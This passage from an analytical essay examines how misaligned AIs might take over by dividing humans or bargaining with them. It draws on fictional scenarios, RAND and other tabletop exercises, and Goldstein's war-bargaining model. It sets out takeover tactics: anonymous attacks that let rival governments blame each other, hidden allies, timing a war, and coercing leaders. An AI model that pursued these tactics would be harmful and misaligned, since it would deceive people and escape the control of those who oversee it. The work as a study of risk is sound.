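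The 10% depends heavily on timing. Veld thinks that if the two AIs had had longer before Elara-3 overtook them, they would have kept exploiting the kinds of attack that are hardest to defend against, and would eventually have taken over. They turn to war because they are running out of time. On this view, dividing humans substitutes for the months the AIs would need to grow stronger, and an AI with no rival close behind it could wait instead.

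*AI 2027* comes closest to a takeover in which division replaces force. By early 2030, the AIs hold decisive power without having fought anyone for it. They use biological weapons only afterwards, when nobody can stop them. But by then the US-China rivalry has also given them armies of robots, so humans who had noticed the danger would still have had to fight them.

None of the three authors describes an AI with no weapons of its own that wins by dividing people. This makes sense because some opponents usually remain after the others have left, like the 40 in the model. An AI could avoid fighting them only if they surrendered, as Russia does in Clymer's story, or never found out that they had an enemy.

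### What happens when people play it out

Tabletop exercises are a useful check on the stories because the players, rather than an author, decide whether the humans unite.

The AI Futures Project runs a game based on the world of *AI 2027*. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). A third game, Intelligence Rising, began at British universities. Its organisers reported on 43 sessions in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024).

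| Game | Whom people play | Who plays the AI | Do the humans unite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's game | Governments, AI companies and safety researchers | A player | Sometimes; it depends heavily on what the American government wants |
| Robot Insurgency | Senior American security officials | Nobody; it follows a script | They want to work with China once they know an AI is responsible |
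| Intelligence Rising | The United States, China and technology companies | Nobody; dice help decide whether the AI is safe | Usually not; they form an American and a Chinese bloc |

Only the first of these games has an AI that can try to divide people. The person playing the AI draws its goals from a set that includes misaligned, aligned and mixed ones, so the other players don't know at first whether it is working against them.

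One player has described two sessions with opposite results. In one, the American government was more competent and more worried about AI than the players expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. China made a counterproposal, but even trading partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing Washington to support it. In the other session, the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, but it had little to offer the United States, which was ahead and didn't want to stop, and the AIs won easily.

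In the second session, the AIs exploited conflicts between humans wherever they found them, but it was the Americans who refused to pause. This is closer to *AI 2027* than to Clymer's war. Brazil's behaviour in the first session raises a doubt about Veld's scenario, where Brazil defies American threats and hosts Agent-4. But China was asking for diplomatic support, whereas Agent-4 offers its hosts powerful technology, which might make the risk seem more worthwhile.

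Two sessions can't show much about the real world. The second began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to bargain. Whoever runs the game also has to decide quickly whether an attempt at persuasion works, and the player who described the sessions wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive. Kokotajlo says that upheaval followed by a grand treaty happens quite often in these games, which suggests that players sometimes unite after a crisis, but he gives no count.

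RAND's exercise is more informative about what people do when they don't know who attacked them. In each two-hour session, players act as senior officials advising the US president. A cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and have begun to take over factories.

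Smith and colleagues found that the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to get ahead of any Chinese move around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to secure networks and stop the AI from spreading. They thought the United States couldn't do both, because it would be very hard to mobilise against China while asking for its help.

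This suggests an easier way to divide people than U3's. An AI could attack anonymously and let each government suspect its usual enemy, without inventing an invasion plan or imitating a commander. If the plan had only two steps, each with a 90% chance of working, it would succeed 81% of the time. The players also said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses, so a second anonymous attack might provoke them more than a careful forgery would.

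But the same exercise suggests that the division might end as soon as people identified the attacker. In all four sessions, players who knew that an AI was responsible called international cooperation vital, including with China. They wanted the two governments to set up a private channel before such a crisis. They still had some worries about China, since they also asked for ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the emergency.

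The evidence has clear limits. Every player took an American role, so the exercise shows that they would have liked Chinese help, not that China would have given it. They also knew from the script that an AI was definitely responsible, whereas a real AI would try to keep that in doubt. According to the report, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre has run hundreds of broadly similar simulations, but Smith and colleagues cover only four.

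The game Intelligence Rising shows how people behave when no AI is trying to divide them. Usually two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each turn they choose policies and research projects, some in secret. The companies nearly always end up racing, and each tends to side with its own government, though nobody tells it to. In quite a few games, the trailing bloc attacks the leader before the leader can finish building the most advanced AI.

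Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that players often try to negotiate a deal near the end, when the danger is obvious, but usually run out of time. When players do sign an agreement, some often break it. In one example, a company promises to pause AI development until the safety research is complete, then continues in secret. The best results come when players recognise the danger early, build trust over several years and agree on strict inspections.

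So people playing this game often fail to form a blocking coalition even when no AI is trying to divide them. If real governments behave similarly, an AI wouldn't need much skill to keep them apart, and might only have to avoid giving them a reason to unite. The game may exaggerate how hard it is to cooperate, because each team has its own conditions for winning and the designers made companies race ahead unless governments act. But the players were unusually aware of the risks and still found cooperation difficult. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI or its governance, or were training to.

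Early versions of the game included additional teams, but those without their own advanced AI could do very little and seldom changed the outcome. This suggests that an AI would gain little by recruiting weaker states unless it could make them much stronger, as Agent-4 promises to do.

The findings rely on the memories of three organisers, who also helped design the game and write the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the games. Like RAND's exercise, the game has no AI that lies, makes offers or changes its plan. The two exercises therefore provide some evidence about how divided people are to begin with, but almost none about how much further an AI could divide them.

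### Making a deal instead

An AI that can't be sure of winning could also bargain. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, uses a standard model of war to ask when this would work. He focuses on AIs about as powerful as humanity, since a much stronger AI would have little reason to bargain with people.

In the model, an AI and humans dispute a pot of resources. War destroys a fraction *d* of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. If the AI has a chance *p* of winning, war is worth on average *p*(1 − *d*) of the pot to the AI and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to humans. These add up to 1 − *d*, so avoiding war saves a fraction *d* of the pot that the two sides can share.

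Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of winning a war against humans, and the war would destroy 20% of the resources at stake. On average, the AI would end up with 8% of the original resources and humans with 72%. Both would do better with any deal that gives the AI between 8% and 28%.

Dividing people would improve the AI's terms. If it raised its chance of winning to 30%, both sides should prefer a deal that gave it between 24% and 44%. So an AI could divide people to prepare for a bargain as well as for an attack, and could gain from doing so without fighting. Agent-4 does this in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where it settles for a quarter of space after failing to start a larger war.

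By this model, giving three-quarters of space to AIs with a 10% chance of winning looks far too generous if space is all that is at stake. In that case, humans should accept the deal only if they expect war to destroy more than about 72% of space. But the deal also lets humans keep Earth, which a war might have ruined.

Goldstein thinks such bargains could easily fail, however, partly because the two sides may disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its chance at 60% while humans put it at 10%, the AI will want at least 48% of the pot and humans at least 72%. These demands add up to 120%, so no deal can satisfy both. Such disagreement is likely because nobody has fought such a war before, and a model's test scores don't show how it would do in one. Each side also has a reason to bluff.

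Dividing humans secretly makes the disagreement worse, because an AI with hidden allies is stronger than it looks and can't prove its strength without revealing them. Agent-4 has less of this problem because everyone knows it has hosts, though it still hides its weapons.

A deal can also fail because one side is getting stronger. Suppose humans and an AI bargain over two equal pots, one in each of two rounds, and the AI has a 10% chance of winning a war now and a 60% chance later. War destroys a fifth of what is at stake, and whoever wins a war in the first round keeps what is left of both pots. Humans who fight now can expect 72% of each pot, or 144% of a single pot in total. If they wait, the stronger AI could hold them to 32% of the second pot, so they would get only 132% even if it gave them the whole of the first. They would do better to attack at once, and an AI that foresaw this might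 attack first.

Goldstein expects AIs to be the side that gains strength, since developers keep improving them and they may improve themselves. He thinks an off switch would be especially hard to agree on, because an AI that accepted one would immediately become weaker. In Veld's scenario, Agent-4 and its ally are the ones losing ground to Elara-3, and Consensus-1 is the AIs' solution.

Even if a war began, both sides might want to limit it. They would need a boundary that each expected the other to respect, such as a coastline. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious points of agreement "focal points". Goldstein worries that humans and AIs would have few of them, because an AI may have no cities or civilians for its enemy to spare. Veld's AIs do find a very obvious boundary, leaving Earth to humans and dividing up the rest of the universe.

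Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AIs a place in political institutions or territory of their own. Better measurement would help humans and AIs agree about who would win a conflict. Limits on growth would make promises easier to trust. But giving AIs political roles or territory could backfire with an AI that wanted to divide people. If humans offered an AI more as it became more dangerous, it would have a reason to recruit allies before negotiating. Humans could reduce that incentive by making an offer early and refusing to improve it in response to threats.

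They would also need a way to talk to the AI. In RAND's exercise, the AI never communicates, so the players can't find out its goals. The players asked for a better understanding of the motives such an AI might have, which they would need before they could offer it anything.

Goldstein treats humanity as one party, but no single government could make a deal on everyone's behalf. An AI could make each government a separate offer, as U3 does when it promises vaccines and crops to any country that surrenders. A united world might have traded its remaining missiles and factories for better terms. Instead, Russia bargains alone while its people are dying, and U3's soldiers put an explosive around its president's neck.
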